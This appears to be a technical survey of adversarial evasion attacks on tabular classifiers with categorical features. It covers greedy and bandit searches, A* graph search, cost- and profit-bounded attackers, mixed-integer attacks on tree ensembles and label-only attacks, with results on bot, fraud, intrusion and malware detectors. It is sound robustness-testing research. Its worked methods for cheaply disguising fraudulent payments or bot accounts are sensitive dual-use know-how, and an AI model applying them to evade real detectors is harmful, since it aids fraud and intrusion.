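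It is unclear how often FEAT should restart. The main text recommends setting τ to a third of the budget, which is fewer than two rounds for a budget of five, but the appendix reports the best results with five or six rounds. With so few rounds, the bandit can learn little, and FEAT behaves much like a greedy search over the features that the gradient ranks highest.

FEAT's theoretical guarantee is also of little use for such short attacks. It bounds the regret, the total reward lost by choosing inferior features. For each candidate feature, the bound includes a term of 16 · log T, where T is the number of rounds. For five rounds this term is 25.8, but an attack with rewards between 0 and 2 can lose at most 10 in total.

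### FEAT compared with greedy search

Bao and colleagues tested the attacks on the intrusion reports, allowing five changes to each, and on 5,000-bit malware records, allowing 14. FEAT-B selects features at random instead of using the gradient. GradAttack is their name for the method of Lei and colleagues. The table shows success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Access | Intrusion reports | Malware records |
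|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | Scores | 80% (37,000) | 88% (213,256) |
| FEAT-B | Scores | 74% (2,500) | 87% (9,959) |
| GradAttack | Gradients | 59% (2,100) | 67% (18,563) |
| OMPGS | Gradients | 77% (127) | 80% (27,758) |
| FEAT | Gradients | 92% (111) | 91% (5,923) |

FEAT had the highest success rate on both datasets and used the fewest queries. It was also the fastest, averaging 0.28 seconds per intrusion report and 2.9 seconds per malware record, compared with 136 and 435 seconds for FSGS.

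FSGS needed 37,000 queries rather than 111 partly because it does not use gradients. An attacker who sees only scores would have to use something like FEAT-B, which still needed far fewer queries than FSGS but succeeded less often on the intrusion reports.

The figure of 111 is also hard to reconcile with the published cost of FEAT, (L · M + τ) · T. With 1,103 values per feature, trying every value of even one feature would take about ten times as many queries. The program may first use the gradient to select a few values, or it may count a whole batch of records as one query. The same doubt applies to the 127 queries of OMPGS. To compare query counts, a tester should therefore count every record that the model classifies and report gradient computations separately.

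FSGS succeeded less often than FEAT, which is surprising because it searches much more thoroughly. Bao and colleagues stopped every attack after 1,000 seconds, which probably prevented some FSGS attacks from succeeding. On the malware records, FSGS averaged about 490 queries per second, so it could complete only six rounds within the limit. A seventh would bring the total to about 630,000 queries. FSGS therefore reached its 88% success rate with roughly six changes or fewer, while FEAT could use all 14.

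The time limit can't fully explain the results on the intrusion reports. In a second test with six changes allowed, FSGS ran several times faster but succeeded in only 85% of cases, compared with 94% for FEAT. Xu and colleagues reported 91.2% for a simpler greedy search on the same kind of reports with five changes. They attacked a different trained model, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that greedy search can do better than 80%.

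The intrusion data are also unusually easy for a method that ranks features. Changing one log entry shifted the classifier's confidence by more than 0.5 on average, while every other entry shifted it by less than 0.2. Once the gradient has identified this entry, little searching remains. This probably explains why FEAT beat FEAT-B by 18 percentage points there. On the malware data, where the bits all had similar effects, the lead was only four points.

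Tests with different values of α suggest that the uncertainty bonus helps. Without the variance term, FEAT's success rate on the intrusion reports fell from 92% to 81%, and the number of queries tripled. On the malware records, α = 2, 4 and 8 gave identical success rates and query counts, most likely because the rewards hardly varied.

### Later attacks on categorical features

More recent work has mostly moved away from greedy search. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), by several of FEAT's developers, proposes a metric that measures how sensitive a classifier is to each feature without running an attack. This is faster, but it doesn't produce a record that the classifier gets wrong. The query-based attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues list for the years since 2020 include several genetic algorithms, which keep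 a population of altered records and combine the most successful ones. This population can retain a swap that seems to hurt the attack until another swap that works with it appears.

Greedy search remains useful as a basic test because most of the attacks in the benchmark by He and colleagues barely change categorical features. One round of greedy search would find any single category swap that fools the classifier but that these attacks miss.

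All the greedy methods described here need scores or gradients. If the attacker sees only labels, the search has no basis for choosing between unsuccessful swaps. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) introduces a label-only attack for tables with mixed column types, which searches along the decision boundary instead. Greedy search also treats all swaps as requiring equal effort unless the tester assigns them weights, whereas *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) presents a method that searches a graph of possible changes for the successful one requiring the least effort.

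## Graph search for the cheapest successful change

A greedy search stops at the first successful attack it finds, which may not be the cheapest. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees*, by Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), treats finding the cheapest attack as a shortest-path problem on a transformation graph. Each node is a valid record that the attacker can reach, and each edge is a single allowed change, weighted by its cost. An attack is a path from the original record to one that the classifier gets wrong, and its cost is the sum of the weights along the path.

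The graph also includes the attacker's limits. For example, if an account can only get older, no edge leads to a lower age. Each edge's weight can be the dollar cost of the change, or every change can have a weight of 1.

Suppose in the four-feature example every swap to B costs $10 and every other swap costs $3. A single swap from A to B succeeds for $10. Two swaps from A to C also succeed, lowering the score from 0.9 to −0.1, and cost $6. An attack that minimizes the number of changes would choose the single swap, but the two swaps are the cheapest path in the graph.

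The program generates a record's neighbours only when the search reaches that record, so it doesn't have to build the whole graph in advance. It also keeps a list of the records it has already examined, because the same changes in a different order lead to the same record. In a toy example from the paper, a bot operator changes an account's age and its number of replies by one at a time. If each can move by at most 30 in either direction, there are only 61² = 3,721 records, however many routes connect them.

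### One algorithm with different queues

Several well-known searches follow the same steps:

1. Put the original record in a queue.
2. Take out the record with the lowest queue value. If the classifier gets it wrong, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, generate its neighbours and add them to the queue. If the search has reached one of them before, keep the cheaper route.
4. Return to step 2, until the queue is empty.

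The searches differ in how they calculate the queue value and how many records they keep. In the table, g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost.

| Search | Queue value | Records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | g | all |
| A* | g + h | all |
| Weighted A* | g + ε · h, with ε above 1 | all |
| Greedy best-first search | h | all |
| Beam search | any of these | the best B |
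| Hill climbing | any of these | the best one |

The paper's table gives only the cost of the last step where it should give g, the total cost of the path so far. An implementation has to sum the costs along the whole path, because a search that used only the last step's cost could return an attack whose many low-cost steps add up to a high total.

Uniform-cost search examines records in order of cost and tests each one when it leaves the queue. In the example with prices, it tests the original record, then the four records with one C, which cost $3 each, and then finds a successful record with two Cs for $6. The records with one B cost $10 and entered the queue in the first round, and the classifier misclassifies them too. If the search tested records as soon as it generated them, it would stop at one of these and return a $10 attack.

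Uniform-cost search needs only the predicted label of each record, so it works against any classifier. It finds combinations that greedy search misses, such as the new protocol and new service that evade detection only together. Its drawback is that it has to examine many records, including every one with a lower cost than the attack it returns.

### A lower bound for linear models

A* saves work by first examining records that seem close to the decision boundary. It still finds a cheapest attack if h, its estimate of the remaining cost, never exceeds the true remaining cost. For a linear model, Kulynych and colleagues calculate such an estimate from the model's weights.

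Let the score be f(x) = w · x + b, and let the cost of an edge be the Lp norm of the change. To bring the score to zero, the total change Δ must satisfy w · Δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

|w · Δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖Δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Dividing by ‖w‖_q, which mathematicians call the dual norm, gives the bound:

‖Δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

For the L1 norm, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, since moving one coordinate by 1 can shift the score by at most that weight. In the four-feature example, the bound is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, just under the true L1 distance of 2 for one swap. The bound is lower because it ignores the encoding. Raising one B coordinate from 0 to 1.8 would bring the score to 0, but no valid record contains such a value.

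With this estimate, A* gives each record with one B a queue value of 2 + 0 = 2. The records with one C still score 0.4, so their queue value is 2 + 0.4 / 0.5 = 2.8. A* therefore examines a successful record immediately after the original. Uniform-cost search gives all eight neighbours a queue value of 2, so it may examine all four records with a C before any with a B.

A* can't return an attack that costs more than the cheapest one, because h never overestimates the remaining cost. The bound used for h is at most the distance from a record to any successful one, and by the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the length of any path between them. Suppose the cheapest attack costs 6 and the queue already contains another successful record that costs 10. Since h is 0 for successful records, that record's queue value is 10. The queue also contains a record on the cheapest path, whose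 cost so far plus h is at most 6, so A* takes that record first.

The choice of norm makes a large difference, even when every swap costs the same. These are the values for the four-feature example:

| Norm | Cost of one swap | Lower bound | Bound as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.64 | 45% |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.225 | 23% |

If the estimate is much smaller than the cost of one swap, A* behaves almost like uniform-cost search and has to examine nearly all records with fewer changes before those with more.

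Kulynych and colleagues leave the bound for dollar prices to future work. For a linear model with a fixed price for every swap, the tester can calculate it from the swap that lowers the score most per dollar. In the example with prices, a swap to B lowers the score by 0.10 per dollar, and a swap from A to C lowers it by about 0.17 per dollar. No path can lower the score by more per dollar than its best swap does, so lowering it by 0.9 costs at least $5.40. The cheapest attack costs $6.

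### The Twitter bot study

Kulynych and colleagues tested A* on a detector of automated Twitter accounts. The data covered 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, with columns such as the number of tweets, the account's age and the apps used for posting. The team divided each numeric column into 20 buckets with roughly equal numbers of accounts and one-hot encoded the buckets. The detector was a logistic regression with an accuracy of 88%, compared with 65% for the random baseline. The attack started from the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots.

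One change moves a numeric column up or down by one bucket, or adds or removes one app. Each change has an L1 cost of 2. With 11 numeric columns and six apps, a record has at most 28 neighbours, but the whole graph can contain about 10¹⁶ records.

On average, the attacker needed 2.2 changes to make the detector classify a bot as human, and 3.9 to make it do so with 75% confidence. In one published example, the bot stopped using one type of app and moved up one bucket in the number of tweets it had marked as favourites. The detector's confidence that the bot was human rose from 12% to 54%.

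The smallest successful change was up to 26 times as large as the continuous estimate, which is the L1 distance to the decision boundary if coordinates can take any value. The ratio is this large when a bot is very close to the boundary. At a continuous distance of 0.077, a tiny fractional change would be enough, but the attacker has to make one complete change, which has an L1 distance of 2. Reporting the continuous distance would make the detector look far more fragile than it is.

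A* examined up to 32 times fewer records than uniform-cost search. It wasn't always faster, because calculating the estimate also takes time, and Kulynych and colleagues attribute some of the delay to their Python code. With L2 or L-infinity costs, A* examined fewer records than uniform-cost search but took about as long.

Weighted A* multiplies h by ε, which gives priority to records near the boundary. With ε = 5, this cut the running time by a factor of about 1,000. The attack it finds has at most ε times the minimum cost, because some record on the minimum-cost path always has a queue value of at most ε times that path's cost. In practice, for every ε up to 10, all attacks that only had to change the prediction had minimal cost, and the attacks with 75% confidence had at most 1.2 times the minimum cost.

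Hill climbing did equally well without any guarantee, which suggests this detector is an easy case, since changes don't interact in a linear model. The search still needed some guidance, because random estimates led to attacks that cost up to 11 times the minimum.

### What non-linear models take away

In a neural network the gradient changes from record to record, so a valid lower bound has to hold over the whole region around a record. Formal verification can provide such a bound for some models, but it takes much more computation and usually works only for Lp norms.

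A simpler option is to replace the weights with the gradient at the current record:

h(x) ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖_q

This estimate can be too high where the model is flat nearby and steep further away, and A* is then no longer guaranteed to find the smallest successful change. Suppose the smallest successful attack consists of two swaps with a total L1 change of 4. If the estimate for the record after the first swap is 9, its queue value is 2 + 9 = 11. The search may then return an attack with an L1 change of 8 or 10 before it examines that record.

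Kulynych and colleagues tried the gradient version on a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, trained on the same Twitter accounts. A* matched the true minimum, which they found with uniform-cost search, every time. It examined far fewer records, but computing the gradients cancelled out the time savings unless they also set ε above 2. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and a tester would need to repeat the comparison with uniform-cost search before relying on it for another model.

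They also tested the attacks found on the logistic regression against four non-linear models. The two neural networks misclassified 49% and 38% of the basic attacks, the boosted trees 74%, and the support vector machine 73%. For attacks with 75% confidence, the rates rose to between 84% and 100%. The cheapest attack barely crosses the boundary of the model it targets, so another model with a slightly different boundary often still classifies the bot correctly. An attacker without access to the real model may therefore do better by making a few extra changes.

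### Attackers with a budget and attackers who want a profit

In 2022, Kireev and colleagues used the same kind of graph to study two attackers. The cost-bounded attacker accepts any successful record that costs at most ε, the same amount for every record. The utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g, such as the amount of a fraudulent payment, and attacks only if he keeps a margin of at least τ:

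g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the attack can't change the gain, this is the same as giving every record its own budget of g(x) − τ. With a margin τ of $50, a fraudster can spend up to $1,950 disguising a $2,000 payment but won't spend anything on a $40 payment.

The graph has an edge between any two records that differ in one feature, so a single step can move a numeric feature to a distant value. Numeric features take values on a grid. A coarse grid makes the search faster but may leave out a cheaper attack between two grid points.

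Their attack, Universal Greedy, keeps only one record in the queue. At each step it chooses the change with the largest improvement per dollar:

(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t)

Here v is the current record, t is a neighbour, and f is the model's score for the class the attacker wants. The attack needs these scores but no gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

Universal Greedy can miss the cheapest successful change. Suppose a fraud detector gives a payment a 30% probability of being honest, and the attacker needs more than 50%. A new device costs $0.10 and raises the probability to 45%, while a new email domain costs $0.20 and raises it to 52%. The device offers more improvement per dollar, so Universal Greedy chooses it. If the new email domain then adds only three points, the probability reaches 48%, and the attacker may have to buy a new card for $20. The total would be $20.30, although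 the email domain alone would have been enough for $0.20.

The published algorithm tests only the record it has chosen. A tester can avoid this mistake by checking all the neighbours first and returning the cheapest successful one. This takes no extra model runs, because the program has already calculated the neighbours' scores.

### Universal Greedy in tests

Kireev and colleagues attacked logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. The table shows success rates averaged across the three models. In the card payment data, the attacker can change the card type, email domain and device, at the prices used above. For the Twitter accounts, the attacker's gain is counted as one dollar per follower.

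| Attacker's limit | Card payments | Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower budget ($10 and $1,000) | 45.3% | 80.2% |
| Higher budget ($30 and $10,000) | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| Cost no higher than the gain | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| No limit | 68.2% | 87.0% |

In the Twitter results, an attacker with $1,000 to spend can disguise four out of five accounts, while one who acts only when the gain is worth the expense would disguise about one in five. The second figure depends on a rough assumption about the value of a follower.

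The 68.2% for card payments is hard to explain. All three changes together cost at most $20.30, so removing the $30 limit should make no difference. With ten or 100 records in the queue instead of one, the success rate was about 56% both with and without the limit. Kireev and colleagues conclude that a longer queue doesn't help, which fits the other results, but the 68.2% probably reflects an error or a different test setting.

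They also compared Universal Greedy with PGD on TabNet, after adapting PGD to prices and categorical features. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and found cheaper attacks at every budget, even when PGD ran for 1,000 steps. PGD may have been at a disadvantage because this version relaxed the one-hot encoding without constraining each group's values to sum to 1. In 2023, Kireev and colleagues replaced this relaxation with the one in Cat-PGD and reported that the old one had performed significantly worse.

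On TabNet, Universal Greedy's attacks cost on average 1.03 times the true minimum, which was found by uniform-cost search. Across all three models, the median ratio was exactly 1, but the average was 1.80 because a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. On the card payments, a ratio above 100 is possible only if the attack uses a new card when a new device or email domain would have been enough, as in the example above.

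The cost-bounded attack on TabNet succeeded on almost all the payments, with an average profit of $125 per successful adversarial example. The changes cost at most $20.30, so this profit mainly reflects the size of the payments, which must have averaged between $125 and about $145. The profit is also calculated as if the fraudster keeps the whole payment. The same assumption gives average profits of $400,000 to $600,000 on home loans, where the gain is the entire loan.

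In another test, the attacker could also raise the payment amount, at a cost of one dollar for each extra dollar. This hardly changed the results. A larger payment brings no additional profit at that price, so it helps only if it makes the detector less likely to flag the payment.

The difference between the two attackers also affects defences. On the home loan data, training a model against cost-bounded attacks gave little protection against utility-bounded ones, and one model trained this way even allowed larger profits than before. Such training gives small and large loans equal weight. Training against utility-bounded attacks, which concentrates on the valuable records, improved robustness against both attackers.

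### A comparison with faster attacks

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues tested a graph search on four datasets and five neural networks, and it had the best result in only one of the 20 combinations. Their own method, CAA, runs the gradient attack CAPGD and then tries a genetic algorithm on the records where CAPGD failed. CAA was up to 418 times faster than the graph search.

The test conditions were unfavourable to graph search. It was limited to 100 iterations, so it was not guaranteed to find the cheapest attack. It also did not account for relations between columns, and the tests counted every record that broke one as a failure. Finally, as explained above, the L2 limit of 0.5 rules out any category swap in plain one-hot encoding, and these swaps are the changes this search handles best.

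The graph search sometimes succeeded where gradient attacks failed. On botnet traffic data, CAPGD left TabNet's accuracy unchanged at 96.1%, while the graph search reduced it to 13.0% and the genetic algorithm reduced it to zero. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) later used CAA and CAPGD because they subsumed the other available attacks. The 2024 tests support this choice for small numeric changes, but they don't show that CAA would find the cheapest combination of category swaps.

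### What the guarantee covers

A search that runs to completion proves that the graph contains no lower-cost attack than the one found, but the proof doesn't cover changes that the tester left out. Adding an edge can lower the minimum cost but never raise it, so an incomplete graph can make a classifier look more robust than it is, as can setting the costs of changes too high.

Kulynych and colleagues changed the graph for their bot detector to estimate what an attack would cost in dollars. The attacker could only buy tweets and replies for $2 each, and likes and retweets for $0.025 each. Successful attacks existed for 70% of the bots and cost $35.70 on average. If the attacker wanted 75% confidence, they existed for 19% and cost $57.60 on average. The same detector looks much safer against this attacker because he can't delete tweets, wait for an account to age or switch apps.

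These prices are lower bounds because they cover only the distance to the near edge of the next bucket. The prices for likes and retweets may be far too low, because the columns contain averages per tweet but the calculation seems to include the price of only one like when the average rises by one. On an account with 50 tweets, raising the average by one would take 50 likes and cost $1.25 instead of $0.025.

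The original graph counts every move to a neighbouring bucket as one change, although the buckets have very different widths. One published attack moves a bot account from the bucket for 56 to 766 tweets to the one for 28 to 55, a single change that may require the owner to delete hundreds of tweets. In another example, the resulting record may be impossible because the attack removes an app from the list but leaves the separate column for the total number of apps unchanged.

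One solution is to change the raw data and then recalculate the columns. Kulynych and colleagues did this in a second study, where they disguised web traffic from a classifier that recognises visited websites. Each edge adds one dummy packet to the recorded traffic, and the program then recomputes all the features. Hill climbing succeeded on all 577 recordings with an average of 12 added packets. The features are always consistent with each other, but the L1 bound no longer applies because one packet can alter many of them.

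*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the costs assigned to changes. The study ran uniform-cost search on web pages with 30 features, each of which can look suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker can only make features look more legitimate. One step costs 1 for surface features, such as the form of the web address, and 4 for infrastructure features, such as the age of the domain. The median minimal cost was 2 for all four models, which ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees. Three low-cost features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes.

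The search took a median of 0.3 seconds per page. This is plausible because at most 496 records lie within a cost of 2, even if all 30 features cost little to change. The search would take much longer on a page where no low-cost change succeeds, since the number of records grows quickly with the cost.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing the features rather than on the type of model. They prove that if some share of the detected pages can evade a classifier with one change at the lowest cost, at least that share has a minimal cost no higher than that. This follows from the definition and doesn't show that every classifier must have such a weakness. A model that ignored the three low-cost features would be unaffected by changes to them, although it might detect fewer phishing pages. With all 30 features, the share was only 31%, so the theorem doesn't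 explain the median of 2.

The median can also hide an improvement. When the attacker could no longer make infrastructure features look fully legitimate, no attack in the graph succeeded on 17 to 19% of the pages against tree ensembles that used mainly those features. The median stayed at 2 because it excludes these pages.

A search that runs out of time can still provide a partial guarantee, as long as it hasn't discarded any records from its queue. If uniform-cost search has examined everything that costs less than $6 without finding an attack, no attack in the graph costs less than $6. If Universal Greedy has found an attack for $8, the cheapest attack costs between $6 and $8.

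## Attacking tree ensembles and other models without gradients

An attacker using graph search has to guess which numeric values are worth trying, but one who can read a tree ensemble can work them out from its thresholds. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a connection had more than 2.5 failed logins, and ends in a leaf that holds a fixed number. The ensemble's score is the sum of the numbers in the leaves reached. Changing a value can affect the score only if the value crosses a threshold. If the trees compare a column with K different thresholds, the attacker has only K + 1 ranges to consider for that column.

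Suppose a connection has three failed logins and the service ftp, and the attacker wants a score below 0. Two trees contribute to the score:

- **Tree 1** adds −0.2 for up to 2.5 failed logins and +0.8 for more.
- **Tree 2** adds −0.3 if the service isn't ftp. If it is, the tree adds +0.4 for up to 1.5 failed logins and +0.1 for more.

| Service | 0 or 1 failed logins | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
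| ftp | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| dns, http or smtp | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With login counts from 0 to 10, there are 44 valid records but only six cases. The gradient is zero wherever it exists, so a gradient attack never changes the record. An attack that estimates derivatives from small changes, such as ZOO, does no better, because lowering the logins from 3 to 2.9, or the ftp bit from 1 to 0.9, leaves the score at 0.9.

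Large steps can skip over a solution. A search that starts at 3 logins and changes the number by two tries 1 and 5 but misses 2, which would have succeeded. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) avoided this by reading the thresholds from the trees and trying values just below and just above each one.

### The exact search as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program minimises a linear cost subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues translate the attack into such a program as follows:

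1. **Splits.** Every distinct condition "x < τ" gets a variable p, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
2. **Order.** If a column has the thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, then p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K. A count below 1.5 is also below 2.5.
3. **Leaves.** Every leaf gets a variable l, and the leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
4. **Paths.** At each split, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to at most p, and those on the "false" side to at most 1 − p. A tree can therefore end only in a leaf that fits the answers.
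5. **Wrong label.** The sum of all leaf values, each multiplied by its variable l, must lie on the attacker's side of 0.
6. **Cost.** The program minimises the distance from the original record, written as a weighted sum of the split variables.

In the example, let a be 1 if the number of failed logins is below 1.5, let b be 1 if it is below 2.5, and let s be 1 if the ftp bit is below 0.5. The order constraint is a ≤ b, and the number of changed features is b + s. The solver returns a = 0, b = 1 and s = 0, which means two failed logins and an unchanged service.

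Solvers use relaxation to compute a lower bound on the objective. They fix variables one at a time and discard every branch whose bound is no better than the best attack found so far. They never accept a fractional solution as an attack, so there is no rounding gap.

The trees know nothing about one-hot groups, so the tester has to add that rule. For K mutually exclusive bits, with pᵢ standing for "bit i is below 0.5", it is

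p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1

Exactly one bit in a one-hot group is 1, so the bits must add up to 1. Without this equation, the solver can report attacks that no record could produce. Suppose a feature has the categories A and B. One tree adds 1.0 for A and −0.4 otherwise, and another adds 1.0 for B and −0.4 otherwise. Both categories score 0.6, but an empty group, with both bits set to 0, scores −0.8.

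Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, use a similar pair of trees to argue that a verifier without the one-hot rule raises false alarms. The alarm in their example is justified, because swapping white for black changes the label, but adding the rule is still the correct remedy.

The equation also needs a variable for every category, including those that no tree tests. The network example tests only ftp, so without the other variables the equation would reduce to s = 0 and forbid every other service. A tester can add the missing variables or instead require that at most one tested bit is active.

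Integer columns need a correction too. The program places a changed value at the nearest edge of its interval, so it would count a move from three logins to two as a distance of about 0.5 instead of 1. If a column has thresholds at 2.3 and 2.6, the interval between them contains no whole number, so the tester has to remove it.

### How long exact search takes

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which have no categorical features. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest models to evade under every distance measure they tried. They then trained a boosted ensemble on more than 11 million altered images. After a day on a six-core processor, the solver was still searching for the best attack on this ensemble. The ensemble withstood changes to a few pixels better than any other model they tested, but it was more sensitive than the original to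 small changes spread over many pixels.

To produce so many images, they used a greedy search that changes one coordinate per round. The search walks through each tree once and records which leaves a single change could reach, which avoids running the model on every candidate value. On tabular data, the search must treat each one-hot group as one feature.

A tester who attacks many records can also reuse what earlier attacks revealed. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), the exact attack on a random forest for forest-cover data took 5.6 hours. Restricting it to the most relevant 5.6% of the features cut this to 13 minutes, but in 10.7% of cases the restricted search missed an attack that existed.

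Much of the later progress comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which solves the same optimisation problem to show a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, built the one-hot rule into their program and allowed a separate cost for each category. They also handled splits that send several categories down the same branch. Rules between columns become inequalities, so "SSH requires TCP" means that the variable for TCP must be at least as large as the one for SSH. This excludes the impossible combinations that PCAA can draw.

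On eight datasets, with forests of 100 trees up to five levels deep, their program averaged between 0.5 and 3 seconds per record. A heuristic that adjusts features to reach favourable leaves returned changes 1.4 to 31.7 times as large as the optimum on six datasets and found no solution on the other two.

Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, replace the linear program with constraint programming, which works directly with short lists of allowed values. They encode each numeric value as the number of the interval it falls in, and require exactly one active column in each one-hot group. On Adult, the median time, including building the model, was 4.6 seconds, compared with 10.3 for Parmentier and Vidal's method. Both methods found and proved the optimum for more than 99% of the records within 15 minutes, for random forests and for boosted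 trees. When each tree cast a single vote, a solver based on Boolean logic was usually even faster.

These ensembles were much smaller than the thousand-tree model that Kantchelian and colleagues' solver failed on. For models of about their size, though, a tester has little reason to accept an approximate answer. Relaxing the one-hot bits and rounding afterwards is also unreliable. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports that this sometimes gave poor solutions and sometimes produced records that missed the desired class, even for a single tree.

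### Proving that no attack exists

If the program has no solution, no record within the budget fools the model. Zaro used this to check a suspiciously robust result. At a budget that lets a typical feature roughly double, both a random forest and boosted trees still detected 99.7% of network attacks after the threshold search. The exact program proved that at least 99.8% of the tested attacks could not evade the random forest and 100.0% could not evade the boosted trees. These figures can be slightly higher because the two searches used different samples.

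Zaro suspects that many splits use columns the attacker couldn't change, such as the server's responses. The protocol was also held fixed, so the proof doesn't cover category swaps.

For larger ensembles, it may only be practical to compute a lower bound on the necessary change. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that checking a single tree takes time proportional to its size, while checking an ensemble requires a search for compatible leaves. Its bounds took hundreds of times less computation than the exact program. In an ensemble, a change that fools one tree may be incompatible with the change that fools another. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) therefore proposes restricting the ensemble so that results for individual trees can be combined.

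Like a proof over relaxed records, such a proof stays valid without the one-hot rule, but an attack needs the rule.

### Moving from leaf to leaf

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search among combinations of leaves. Every record ends in one leaf per tree, and together these leaves form its leaf tuple. Two tuples are neighbours if they differ in one tree. The attack works like this:

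1. Generate 20 random inputs that the model gets wrong and move each one towards the original until it is close to the decision boundary.
2. List the neighbouring tuples that some input can actually reach.
3. Among those that the model still gets wrong, move to the one closest to the original record.
4. Stop when no neighbour is closer. Then try random changes to escape, and return the best result from all 20 starts.

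Suppose the search in the two-tree example starts at http with no failed logins. This input falls in tree 1's lower leaf and tree 2's "not ftp" leaf. Changing only tree 2's leaf to "ftp, more than 1.5 logins" changes the input to ftp with two failed logins. This gives a score of −0.1 and returns the service to its original value.

The method saves time by examining only trees whose thresholds keep the current input from moving closer to the original. HopSkipJump and similar attacks follow the decision boundary. For trees, this boundary is made of steps with right-angled corners, and getting around a corner can require first moving away from the original. Moving the input directly to another leaf can jump across the corner.

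The table shows the average largest change in any column for boosted trees, with all columns scaled from 0 to 1. The exact times come from the program of Kantchelian and colleagues.

| Dataset | Leaf search | HopSkipJump | Optimum | Time, leaf search | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.059 | 0.078 | 0.056 | 0.002 s | 0.08 s |
| Forest cover | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.04 s | 10 min |
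| Handwritten digits | 0.029 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 0.24 s | 375 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 52 min |

Across nine datasets, the leaf search's changes were between 1.00 and 2.15 times the size of the smallest change that would work. On the digit data they were typically twice as large as necessary, so a failed attack at a fixed budget is weak evidence of robustness there.

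These results don't carry over directly to categorical features, because Zhang and colleagues let every column take any real value. The forest-cover data contain 44 yes/no bits that encode two categorical features, and a change of 0.03 can't turn any of them from 0 to 1.

A tester can adapt the search by storing, for each categorical feature, the set of categories that a leaf allows. The program then has to check a new leaf against what all the other trees allow together, because comparing trees in pairs is no longer enough. Pairwise comparison works for numeric intervals because intervals that overlap in pairs all share a common value. For a feature with categories A, B and C, however, the conditions "not A", "not B" and "not C" are compatible in pairs, but no category satisfies all three.

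### Category swaps with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels can't read thresholds or leaf values. The Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced for images, makes small random changes and keeps those that leave the label wrong. For tabular data, the attacker can instead start from a real record that already gets the desired label, set one feature at a time to its value in the original record, and keep each change if the label stays wrong. Every query is then a valid encoding, and the method works for any kind of classifier.

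In the four-feature example, an attack that starts with B in every feature can restore three of them to A. The fourth attempt fails, so one swap remains after four queries. If the attack starts with C everywhere, it gets stuck with two Cs, because restoring either one raises the score to 0.4. It can escape by also trying sideways swaps, such as changing one C to B, which keeps the label wrong and allows the other C to return to A.

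*Boundary on the Table* combines such swaps with SHAP values, which measure each feature's contribution to a prediction. The attack picks influential features more often, adding random noise to numeric columns. In categorical columns, it more often chooses categories with similar SHAP values. It makes larger changes until the label flips, then repeatedly tests points between the last correctly classified input and the first misclassified one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values and replaces each categorical result with the nearest allowed category.

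The attack does not keep categories valid at every step. Its search between two inputs mixes them linearly, so a point halfway between ftp and http has the one-hot values 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. The published algorithm submits this point to the classifier without repairing it first, and a system that accepts only service names couldn't answer such a query. The paper says that projecting every edit onto allowed values guarantees a valid result, but it doesn't report what share of outputs were valid. In the pseudocode for the full attack, the loop can return as soon as the label is wrong, possibly before any repair.

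The tests covered logistic regression, a decision tree, random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost, TabPFN (a neural network pretrained for tables) and the language model RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on Titanic passengers, tic-tac-toe boards and a balance-scale dataset. On credit card approvals and forest cover, it succeeded in 95.4 to 97.6% of cases, except against RoBERTa without fine-tuning, where it succeeded in 100%. That model had classified only 22 to 53% of the records correctly before the attack.

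These rates are hard to interpret because the results don't include the number of changed features or the distance from the original. Without a limit on either, an attacker can turn any tic-tac-toe board into one with the opposite result. The true class may also change, since the rules of the game determine who has won, and the weights and distances determine which way a scale tips. Replacing an x with an o always produces an impossible board because the players take turns.

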